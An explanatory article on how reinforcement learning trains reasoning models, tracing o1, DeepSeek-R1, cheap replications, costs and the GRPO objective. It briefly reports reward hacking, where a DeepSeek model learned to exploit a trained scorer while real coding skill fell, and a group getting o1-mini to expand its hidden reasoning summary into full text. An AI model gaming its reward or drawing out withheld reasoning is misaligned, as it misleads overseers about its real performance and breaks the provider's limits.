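# Small-budget replications of reinforcement learning for reasoning after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

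## How reinforcement learning teaches a language model to reason, and how its cost is counted

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI presented such a model, o1, in September 2024 but withheld the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method and two models, R1-Zero and R1, and within days other groups reported cheap versions.

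*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the run that produced R1-Zero at $202,000. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Berkeley, applied the same kind of training to a number game, and Jiayi Pan said readers could see the effect for themselves for less than $30 (Gizmochina, 2025). The first figure is nearly 7,000 times the second, partly because the models differed in size and the tasks in difficulty, and partly because of what each figure leaves out.

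### The training loop

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Pretraining sets these parameters by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not yet learned to follow instructions or to reason at length. R1-Zero started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and which DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

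A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can split a hard calculation into many easy predictions. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write this way more often when it leads to correct answers.

Take a puzzle in the style of Countdown, the game that the Berkeley group used. The numbers are 2, 5, 8 and 20, and the player must combine all four, each once, to reach 53. The model first writes several answers to the same question. It draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the answers differ. Suppose there are four:

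- One works out 20 + 8 × 5 − 2, gets 58 and submits it anyway.
- One submits 20 × 5 − 8 × 2, which is 84.
- One submits 20 × 2 + 13, which does make 53 but uses a number that is not on the list.
- One starts with the same 58, notes that this is too high, doubles the 20 to get 40, sees that 13 remains, and finds 8 + 5.

A short program then checks whether the final expression in each answer uses each of the four numbers once and equals 53. The last answer scores 1 and the others score 0. A score that a rule or program can compute is called a verifiable reward, and training with such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits only tasks that a program can mark. For coding problems, Guo and colleagues ran the model's code against test cases. They left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine.

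The last step is to update the model's parameters. The average score in the group is 0.25, so the correct answer scored 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. The training procedure changes the parameters slightly to make the tokens of the correct answer more probable in their context and the tokens of the wrong answers less probable. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to a question with one another in roughly this way. The process then repeats with new puzzles.

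The checker tested only the final expression, but the update made the model more likely to write all the text that led to it, including the remark that 58 was too high. If answers with such checks are right more often than answers without them, the model learns over thousands of puzzles to check more often, even though nobody wrote it an example of checking. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in R1-Zero's output and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold during training.

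When all four answers fail, every score equals the average, so the update cannot favour any of them. The base model must therefore be able to answer correctly some of the time before training starts. Guo and colleagues likewise say that pretraining on a great deal of mathematics and code let their base model produce plausible answers for reinforcement learning to select from.

The loop also explains much of the difference in price. At each of the 10,400 steps in R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long for most of the run and up to 65,536 at the end. The Berkeley model had 3 billion parameters, and its puzzles, which used a handful of small numbers, needed far less text than olympiad problems.

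### Scoring the result

How good a model looks depends on how many tries it gets. Pass@1 is the share of problems that one sampled answer solves. A single sample is a noisy measure, so researchers usually draw several answers to each problem and average them. If *p*ᵢ is 1 when the *i*-th of *n* answers is right and 0 when it is wrong, then pass@1 for that problem is (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. Here is an invented case with three problems and four answers to each:

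| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 of 4 right | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 33% | 100% |
| After training | 4 of 4 right | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 58% | 67% |

Pass@1 has risen by three quarters while pass@4 has fallen, because the model is now reliable on A and B but no longer solves C. When *k* is large, pass@*k* can be high even if each try is unlikely to succeed. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try will get at least one of ten tries right 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. A high pass@*k* is little use to someone who can't tell which try is correct, but it does indicate how much reinforcement learning can build on in a base model, because the reward can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces.

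The most common test in this work is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for US high-school students. Two exams are set each year, with 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is trivial. R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

AIME has weaknesses as a benchmark. It has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a gain of a few points measured on a few samples may be luck. Guo and colleagues therefore sampled 64 answers per problem in their evaluations. The problems also become public after students take the exam, so a model may have trained on them. The 2024 problems came out before July 2024, the cutoff for DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text. DeepSeek removed text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions or solutions, but its researchers acknowledge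 that such a filter misses paraphrases.

### GPU-hours, dollars and FLOP

Researchers mostly report the size of a reinforcement learning run in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $202,000, which is an estimate and not an amount anyone paid.

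Rental prices vary widely. The price of a one-year contract for the H100, a close relative of the H800, rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 an hour to $2.35. Those figures come from Akash Network, which sells computing time and relays the index behind SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. List prices that IntuitionLabs checked in October 2026 ranged from $3.99 an hour at two smaller providers to $5.97 for capacity booked in advance at Amazon. Across the full range, from $1.70 to $5.97, R1-Zero's hours would cost between $172,000 and $603,000.

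A count of the arithmetic itself does not depend on the rental market. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and total FLOP measures the size of a run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, convert between the units like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

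Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. DeepSeek-V3 serves as a check. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) put its training at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H800's peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in standard 16-bit arithmetic, and at 30% utilisation the formula gives 2.7 million GPU-hours, or $5.4 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours and $5.576 million. (The company did part of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so measured against that format's higher peak the true utilisation was lower.)

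Converting GPU-hours to FLOP is much less precise for reinforcement learning, because the chips spend a large part of the run generating text one token at a time, which leaves most of their arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. On those assumptions, R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours could represent between 4 × 10²¹ and 7 × 10²² FLOP, a twentyfold range. GPU-hours are therefore the safer unit for comparing reinforcement learning runs, provided the chips are similar.

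### Four kinds of cost

Final-run cost is the cost of the one training run that produced the reported model. Epoch AI defines final runs the same way when it estimates OpenAI's spending, and excludes the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for them. DeepSeek's figures of $202,000 for R1-Zero and $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 are both final-run costs. DeepSeek says the V3 figure excludes prior research and trial experiments. It also excludes wages, an objection that the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert raised in January 2025, when he estimated DeepSeek's yearly operating costs at $500 million to more than $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*.

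Discovery cost is everything that goes into finding out that a method works, including failed attempts and smaller trials. Developers seldom publish it. DeepSeek's table of costs omits the experiments it ran before R1-Zero on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024. The rest paid for many lines of work, so multiplying the cost of a final run by ten does not give the discovery cost of one method. Small projects also run experiments they don't report. The research for *DeepLoop* (2026), on a model architecture unrelated to reasoning, used about 3,700 GPU-hours for its main reported experiments and about 7,000 more for exploratory ones left out of the paper.

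Reproduction cost is what someone who already knows the method spends to obtain a stated part of the result. Pan's $30 is a clear example, because he offered it as the price at which a reader could repeat his experiment. It covers reproducing the appearance of self-checking and search in a small model that plays Countdown, but not R1-Zero's AIME score.

Inherited cost is what others had already spent on the base model, data and software that a project gets for free. The Berkeley group started from Qwen2.5, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba gives away, and ran its experiments on veRL, a free software package for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's base model had taken about 2.78 million GPU-hours, more than 27 times the hours of R1-Zero's own run. DeepSeek had paid for those hours itself, so they count as inherited if costs are counted for the project alone, but not if they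 are counted for the whole company. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* lists $294,000 for R1 (a total that includes R1-Zero) and, separately, about $6 million for the base model. An outsider who downloads the base model today inherits all of that $6 million. The training could not have worked without such a base model, because the loop only works on a model that already succeeds sometimes.

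### What "replicating R1" has meant

When Gizmochina reported in a headline that the Berkeley researchers had replicated "DeepSeek AI" for $30, no outsider could have repeated DeepSeek's run exactly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the attempts, notes that the company had released neither its training data nor the settings for its training stages. Researchers instead built systems that resembled R1 in some respect, and three quite different procedures were all called replications.

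Reinforcement learning from a base model repeats the experiment behind R1-Zero. It tests whether a model can learn long reasoning by trial and error alone, without first being trained on examples of it. TinyZero is one such attempt. The test is imperfect because base models may already have learned from other models' answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and any recent base model trained on the web has probably absorbed some too.

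Other projects apply reinforcement learning to a model that already reasons, usually because it has learned to imitate a stronger one. These projects can reach high scores for little money, but they measure how much reinforcement learning adds to existing reasoning and can't show where that reasoning came from. DeepSeek did this to a lesser degree with R1, though not with R1-Zero. Before R1's main reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek trained the base model on thousands of worked examples that it had made by cleaning up R1-Zero's output.

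In distillation, a stronger model writes out solutions and the student model learns to reproduce them token by token, with no trial and error of its own. Training minimises −log π(*c* | *q*), where π(*c* | *q*) is the probability that the student assigns to the written solution *c* given the question *q*. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 samples. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained in this way, reached 72.6% on AIME 2024, not far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, so a test score alone is poor evidence of which procedure produced a model. Later data sets were far smaller. Zhang and colleagues list s1K-1.1, with 1,000 examples, and LIMO, with 817. Imitation on that scale takes very little computing, because the student trains only on finished solutions and the teacher's developer has already done the computing for the millions of attempts behind them.

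## 2021 to January 2025: the public ingredients, o1, and attempts to copy it without the method

Researchers had published most parts of the training loop before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. But the best-known work, much of it from OpenAI, used those parts to train a second model to judge the first model's answers. Outsiders didn't know how OpenAI had made o1, and many who tried to copy it started from that design.

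### The public ingredients

In 2021 even the largest language models were bad at school arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems they had commissioned. A typical problem asks how many cookies each of 16 people gets from four batches of two dozen. The researchers first fine-tuned the models, training them further on a small set of written solutions. Scores rose so slowly with model size that, by the researchers' extrapolation, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3's 175 billion.

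Cobbe and colleagues did better with a verifier, a second model that estimates the probability that a solution is right. They had the first model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the label. For each test problem, the first model again wrote 100 solutions, and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. With a verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion. They give no total for the computing they used, but the verifier's training set held about 750,000 solutions of at most 400 tokens each, or at most 300 million tokens.

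Those 750,000 scored solutions are the same kind of data that RLVR uses, but Cobbe and colleagues used them to train only the verifier, not the solver. They didn't expect a solver to fix a mistake partway through an answer, because "autoregressive models", which produce text one token at a time, "have no mechanism to correct their own errors". They also found that accuracy fell when the verifier had more than 400 solutions to choose from, which they attributed to the growing chance that some wrong solution would get a high score.

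OpenAI refined the model that judges solutions in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), whose lead author, Hunter Lightman, later worked on o1. People marked the individual steps of a solution as right or wrong, and a model, called a process reward model, learned to do the same. Such a model shows where a solution went wrong, which a label on the final answer can't. Building one this way takes a lot of human labour. Math-Shepherd, a later process reward model, avoided that labour by estimating the worth of a step from how often solutions that continued from it reached the right answer.

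In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) at Stanford and Google trained the solver instead, using GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters. They put a few worked examples before each question, and the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, then used the improved model to attempt all the questions again. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

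This is already close to reinforcement learning, as Zelikman and colleagues pointed out. Suppose *x* is a question and *y* its correct answer, and the model writes reasoning *r̂* and answer *ŷ*. To raise the expected number of correct answers, a developer should move the parameters in the direction

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) · ∇ log *p*(*r̂*ᵢ, *ŷ*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) ]

where 1(…) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each correct attempt makes its own text more probable, and wrong attempts drop out of the sum. Fine-tuning on the correct attempts approximates this. In GRPO, by contrast, wrong answers count as well.

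The results were promising but small. GPT-J scored 3.1% on GSM8K with worked examples in its prompt and 10.7% after training. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model 30 times its size that was trained to give the answer directly. Its accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round.

Weak starting models, the sampling method and limited computing power held STaR back. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, answered correctly too rarely to start improving, even on addition. Zelikman and colleagues also took only one answer per question, close to the model's most probable one. When they sampled more randomly, they got more answers that were correct despite bad reasoning, and the trained model became worse. Taking more samples also requires more computing, since ten take about ten times as long as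 one. They capped the length of training on GSM8K to limit the computing required, and left a thorough search for better settings to others because they lacked the computing power.

The last public ingredient appeared in February 2024, when DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its report on DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek used a trained model rather than a fixed rule to score the answers. By then, published work explained how to sample many answers, check them by the final result, and train the model on its own successes. But nobody had publicly shown that a strong base model, trained this way for long enough, would begin to write long reasoning and correct itself.

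### OpenAI's path to o1

Seven of the twelve researchers who wrote the 2021 paper on the first verifiers appear in OpenAI's published credits for o1. Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju are listed among the model's "foundational contributors", as is Lightman, and Jerry Tworek led the project overall.

Soon after the release, three members of the team described in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, how they came to believe in the approach. Lightman had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and the team had built several specialised systems for it. He wasn't convinced at first that the new direction would work, but changed his mind when a model trained with the new method, after a number of fixes, beat all of those systems on the mathematics tests. He then read its chains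 of thought and saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong and look for another approach. He had long waited to see a language model do this, and had come to doubt that one could.

Noam Brown, who had earlier built programs that play poker, tells a similar story. He and his colleagues had discussed at length how to make a model notice its mistakes and try other approaches. Eventually they decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline. It then began to do both without anyone designing those abilities. Brown was persuaded partly by the simplicity of the approach, which suggested to him that it would keep improving at larger scale.

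These accounts contain no figures for computing. Brown says that the work took years, that much of the research came to nothing, and that OpenAI's leadership was willing to keep investing despite early setbacks. Lightman adds that academics who join the company may be surprised by how many of its problems are engineering, such as running new algorithms on new systems at a scale nobody has tried. OpenAI therefore paid for many failures as well as the engineering to run the successful idea at scale, so the cost of the run that produced o1, if the company ever published it, would be only part of what it spent.

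### What the announcement gave away

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version called o1-preview and published results for it and for the stronger o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) has these scores on the 2024 AIME problems, with its earlier model GPT-4o for comparison:

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem (pass@1) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
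| Most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |

(Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, without explaining the difference.) When OpenAI had o1 write 1,000 answers to each problem and used a trained scoring function to choose among them, o1's score rose to 93%.

Two charts mattered more to researchers than the scores. The first showed o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the second showed it rising with the compute used for each answer. Both charts had a logarithmic axis for compute, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. Competitors could see from the charts that the method kept improving with scale, but OpenAI didn't say how much compute any point represented.

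OpenAI also said that it had trained the model with a large-scale, data-efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, and that the model had learned through this training to correct its mistakes and change its approach when stuck. It did not name the base model or its size, describe the training problems, or explain how it scored the answers. It published a few full chains of thought as examples, but users would see only a summary. OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, which required not training that reasoning to be polite, and it did not want to show users unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage. Anyone who wanted to imitate the model could have used visible chains of thought as training data.

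Some of what OpenAI did publish could easily mislead readers about how o1 worked. OpenAI had used a trained scoring function to choose among the 1,000 AIME answers. It had used another to help choose which programs to submit at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where a version of o1 specialised in programming earned 213 points. Submitting programs at random would have earned 156 on average. Readers who knew the papers of 2021 and 2023 had good reason to think that such scoring functions were the key to o1 itself.

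### Four guesses about the method

"Reinforcement learning" covers many procedures, and outsiders' guesses about what OpenAI had done fell into four groups:

- *Filtering.* The model writes many attempts, a checker keeps the correct ones and the model trains on those, as in STaR but on a much larger scale.
- *Step-level rewards.* A process reward model scores each step during training, so that the solver learns which steps to avoid.
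- *Search.* A program explores a tree of possible next steps, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo explored moves on a Go board. It does so either when a user asks a question or beforehand, to produce training data.
- *Stitching.* Developers assemble texts in which a wrong attempt leads to a correction, and the model learns to imitate them.

In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert guessed that o1 combined step-level rewards with search, generating several candidates for each step and rating them before continuing. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, and Lambert doubted that the model was larger than GPT-4o, so he looked for hidden computation that would explain the price. He also thought, much as Cobbe and colleagues had in 2021, that an ordinary language model would stick to an error once it had made one. Since o1 plainly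 recovered from errors, he inferred that something must be grading its steps. An OpenAI representative had said that o1 was a model and "not a system", but Lambert suspected that this description was incomplete.

He was also pessimistic about cost. He thought creating the first examples would be expensive but feasible, since about a thousand might be enough to bring out the behaviour. But the reinforcement learning would need perhaps hundreds of thousands of samples, each costing 10 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary answer, so he concluded that only a few organisations could take part.

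The public evidence already favoured a simpler explanation. In the Sequoia interview, Brown contrasted o1 with AlphaGo, whose tree search worked for Go but not for poker, and stressed how general the new method was. Both he and Lightman described self-correction as having appeared in training, which is hard to reconcile with stitching. OpenAI's results were also consistent with automatic checking. The gains were large in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, while human judges did not prefer o1-preview on some writing tasks. Some outsiders concluded from this pattern that much of the scoring was automatic. But a company's remarks about a secret method are weak evidence, and it was reasonable to doubt them. OpenAI has never published the method, so the best available test of the guesses is to compare them with what DeepSeek later showed to be sufficient. Of these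 guesses, filtering is the closest to R1-Zero's method, except that R1-Zero also learned from wrong answers.

### Building the appearance of reasoning

A group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University began work the day OpenAI announced o1 and published its progress within four weeks. In the first part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) started from the eight chains of thought that OpenAI had released. They counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to map how the reasoning progressed. From this they listed features that long reasoning should have, including reflection and backtracking, and set out to produce texts with these features.

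The researchers built a tree of possible solution steps for each problem. A model proposed several first steps, then several continuations of each, and so on. Three continuations at each of ten levels would produce 59,049 steps at the last level alone, so the researchers needed a judge to cut off bad branches early. They tried Math-Shepherd, but it struggled with hard problems. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, scored 0.855 out of 1 on one test of spotting errors, against 0.734 for Math-Shepherd. An algorithm then went through the finished tree, deliberately taking some wrong branches and turning back from them. Models trained on the raw records of these paths did poorly, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the records as smooth prose.

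Qin and colleagues ended up with 327 examples. A model trained on them scored 47.0% on a 500-problem selection from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, compared with 38.6% when it was trained only on the direct solutions from the same trees. A second version, with different earlier training, gained 8.0 points in the same comparison, so the effect is unlikely to be luck. But o1-preview scored 85.5% on these problems. Qin and colleagues called their approach the most crucial component of o1 that they had decoded, a claim far stronger than can be supported by a gain of about eight points that left the model far below o1-preview.

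One of the published solutions shows that the model had learned to write both checks that catch errors and checks that don't. It was asked to find *a* + *b*, given that 3*t*² + 5*t* + *a* times 4*t*² + *bt* − 2 equals a stated polynomial. It correctly found that *b* = 2, but then made a mistake and got *a* = −3.5. It tested this value on one coefficient, where it gives −17 instead of −16, and still wrote that the result "checks". A second test gave 6 = 7, so it wrote "Wait a second", went back and found the correct *a* = −3. A model trained by imitation learns both kinds of check equally well, whereas a reward for the final answer favours only checks that catch errors.

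Qin and colleagues came much closer to the later recipe in a stage of their work that they played down. They had their model write 20 answers to each of 12,000 training problems, automatically sorted the 240,000 attempts into right and wrong by the final answer, and trained the model to prefer the right ones through direct preference optimisation. This raised the scores of the two versions of the model by only 0.2 and 1.2 points. The model went through this process once, on a fixed batch of its own answers, while R1-Zero wrote fresh answers throughout its training, more than 20 times as many in all. The Shanghai group also started from DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter base model, whose accompanying report described GRPO. The group listed reinforcement learning as a next step.

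Others built on search and step-level judges more directly. OpenR, an open software project from October 2024, combined process reward models, reinforcement learning and guided search. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers published rStar-Math, which used tree search to produce step-by-step solutions for training small models and trained another small model to judge the steps. They reported that a 7-billion-parameter model could match o1-preview on MATH. Search could therefore raise mathematics scores, but it was complicated because it required building and maintaining both a search procedure and a judge. DeepSeek later reported that its own trials of tree search and step-level rewards had failed.

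### Copying the answers

In its next publication, the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the Shanghai group stopped trying to produce long reasoning itself and got it from OpenAI's models. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of ways to reproduce o1, the group got around the hidden chain of thought by asking o1-mini to expand the summary it shows users back into full reasoning.

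Their student was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. They first trained it on solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to be longer and more detailed, so that it would get used to the format. They then trained it on tens of thousands of samples from its teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini. In their test, it solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems of 2024, while o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini solved 21. They announced that they had surpassed o1-preview, but the two models were level, since the margin was one problem and OpenAI's own table gives o1-preview an average of 44.6%, or 13.4 problems out of 30.

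Even so, ten weeks after the announcement a university group had matched the first public reasoning model on its main test using only fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues presented this as a warning. They argued that a student model cannot surpass its teacher by imitation, and that young researchers who only copy will not learn to find new methods. They also claimed that many other groups were copying models in this way without saying so. This was a common suspicion, but they didn't show it for any particular group. Open-o1, another project that autumn, released a set of long solutions and used it to train models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which improved on reasoning tests. It didn't say where the solutions came from, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* suggests they may have come from human experts or a strong language model.

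Huang and colleagues graded seven projects out of 100 for openness, meaning how much each developer explained, regardless of how well its model worked. Skywork o1, from the Chinese company Kunlun, got 0. K0-math, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got 16 and DeepSeek-R1-Lite got 20, both entirely for explaining how they had tested their models. Open-o1 got 33. The graders gave their own two reports 76 and 79 and called the 79 a perfect score, though they noted in a footnote that OpenAI's terms of use kept them from fully disclosing their distillation. By late November 2024 several companies had models they presented as rivals to o1, but outsiders could learn almost nothing from them about how to make one.

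### Those who were close

In the same month, Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published the method that gave RLVR its name. They released their Tülu 3 models with data, code and a full description. In the last stage, they trained the model on questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, and on instructions whose completion a program could check. This stage used no process reward model or search.

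Tülu 3 still did not look like o1. The team used RLVR as a final step to add a little accuracy to models that had already learned from written examples and human-style preferences to give fairly short answers. They did not start from a base model or run the stage long enough for answers to grow to thousands of tokens. Lambert did notice that when such training continued, models began to write remarks like "wait, let me check my work". His institute had the reward rule and a first sign of the effect two months before DeepSeek published, and two months after Lambert had guessed at something much more elaborate.

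Two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, went further. In late November 2024 Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote long chains of thought full of doubts and second attempts. Anyone could download and run it, but Alibaba did not explain how it had trained the model. Its release showed that a reasoning model could be far smaller than most people assumed o1 to be, and gave imitators visible reasoning to train their own models on. Moonshot followed k0-math with Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, at almost the same time as DeepSeek's R1, and this time published a detailed report. Its researchers had trained the model by reinforcement learning on long answers, and they emphasized that they had used neither tree search nor process reward models. Moonshot and DeepSeek arrived separately at much the same simple design, which suggests that a well-equipped group that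 had seen o1's results did not need unusual luck to find it.

### Whether computing or information was missing

Almost anyone could have run a small version of the experiment in the autumn of 2024. The base model for TinyZero, the $30 run from Berkeley, came from the Qwen2.5 family, which Alibaba had released in September, a week after OpenAI announced o1. The reward was a few lines of code. The Shanghai group was fine-tuning a model 24 times as large, so a lack of computing power cannot explain why it did not try this first. It worked on trees and judges because it misjudged what was needed.

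In 2022 the obstacle was different. Zelikman and colleagues had most of the method but a weak model. GPT-J could solve only about 3% of GSM8K even when given worked examples, so it produced few correct solutions to train on. Better instructions would not have helped them much. They needed a strong base model, and only companies with far larger budgets could pay to pretrain one. By late 2024 several such companies were giving their base models away.

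However, the $30 figure makes the outsiders' chances look better than they were. A small model that learns to check its sums in a number game looks important to someone who already knows that the same training, on a larger scale, produces a model like R1. Before that it might have seemed a curiosity, as STaR's success with addition largely had. Lightman, who had far more evidence, was convinced only when the method beat everything else his team had built. An outsider would have needed a run more like R1-Zero's, and a base model as strong as DeepSeek's, to get evidence of that kind. Lambert was right that few organisations could afford this, and wrong only about the small version, which he had no reason to think would work.

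The release of o1 showed other laboratories that reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth a large investment, and OpenAI's charts indicated that further investment would keep improving results. That was nearly enough for a company with its own base models, engineers and chips to develop a similar model. Groups without those resources had a greater need for the details OpenAI had not published, because they could not afford to test several designs at scale and keep the best. They mostly chose designs that resembled o1's visible behavior, and the ones that scored well did so largely with help from stronger models.

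It is harder to say how much time the announcement saved the companies. DeepSeek showed a model ten weeks after the September announcement and published its recipe after a little over four months. But it had already published GRPO seven months before o1 appeared, and rumours of a reasoning breakthrough at OpenAI had been circulating since November 2023.

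## January 2025: DeepSeek publishes a recipe, and later its costs

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1 for anyone to download, with a report, *DeepSeek-R1*, on how it had trained them. The method was simpler than most outsiders had guessed. DeepSeek had used no tree search or process reward model, and it had given R1-Zero no written examples of reasoning to imitate. But the report left out the costs and included few of the settings needed to repeat the run. DeepSeek published most of this information later, along with more of its failed attempts.

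### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek placed each question inside a short template. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons and then answers, with one pair of markers around the reasoning and another around the answer. DeepSeek left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy because it wanted to see what the training would produce without one.

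DeepSeek's reasoning questions covered mathematics (26,000 questions), competitive programming (17,000), multiple-choice science (22,000) and logic (15,000). At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It received an accuracy reward for a correct final answer or working code, and a format reward for keeping its reasoning between the markers.

DeepSeek avoided trained scoring models at this stage because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the scoring instead of getting better at the task. When DeepSeek used a trained model to score helpfulness, the reward kept climbing while performance on programming problems from Codeforces fell.

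After 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero had reached its final AIME 2024 score of 77.9%. (The January report gave the score as 71.0%. The higher figure appears in the press summary that Nature Asia carried when the journal Nature published the work in September.)

Accuracy improved the most on hard problems. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH set, it climbed from about 55% to 90% over the run, while on the three easiest levels it quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Neither reward depended on length, so presumably longer answers were right more often.

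The word "wait", a sign of self-correction, was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent only after step 8,000, by which time the model had written about four million answers. The January report included an excerpt from the middle of training in which the model stopped partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek called this an aha moment for its researchers too. The word counts are better evidence than a single excerpt because they cover the whole run, but they don't show how often the model found a real mistake after writing "wait". According to Scientific American, DeepSeek later toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model in response to peer reviewers.

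### The GRPO objective

Suppose the model writes *G* answers *o*₁, …, *o*_G to a question *q*, and they receive rewards *r*₁, …, *r*_G. GRPO looks for parameters θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ) ]

where

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π_θ(oᵢ | q) − log[ π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π_θ(oᵢ | q) ] − 1

E is the average over questions and sampled answers. Each π is the probability that a version of the model assigns to an answer. π_θ is for the current model, π_old for the version that generated the answers, and π_ref for an earlier copy kept for reference.

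*Aᵢ*, the advantage, measures how much better an answer did than the rest of its group. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and ignore the format reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about the task from the compute DeepSeek used to generate them.

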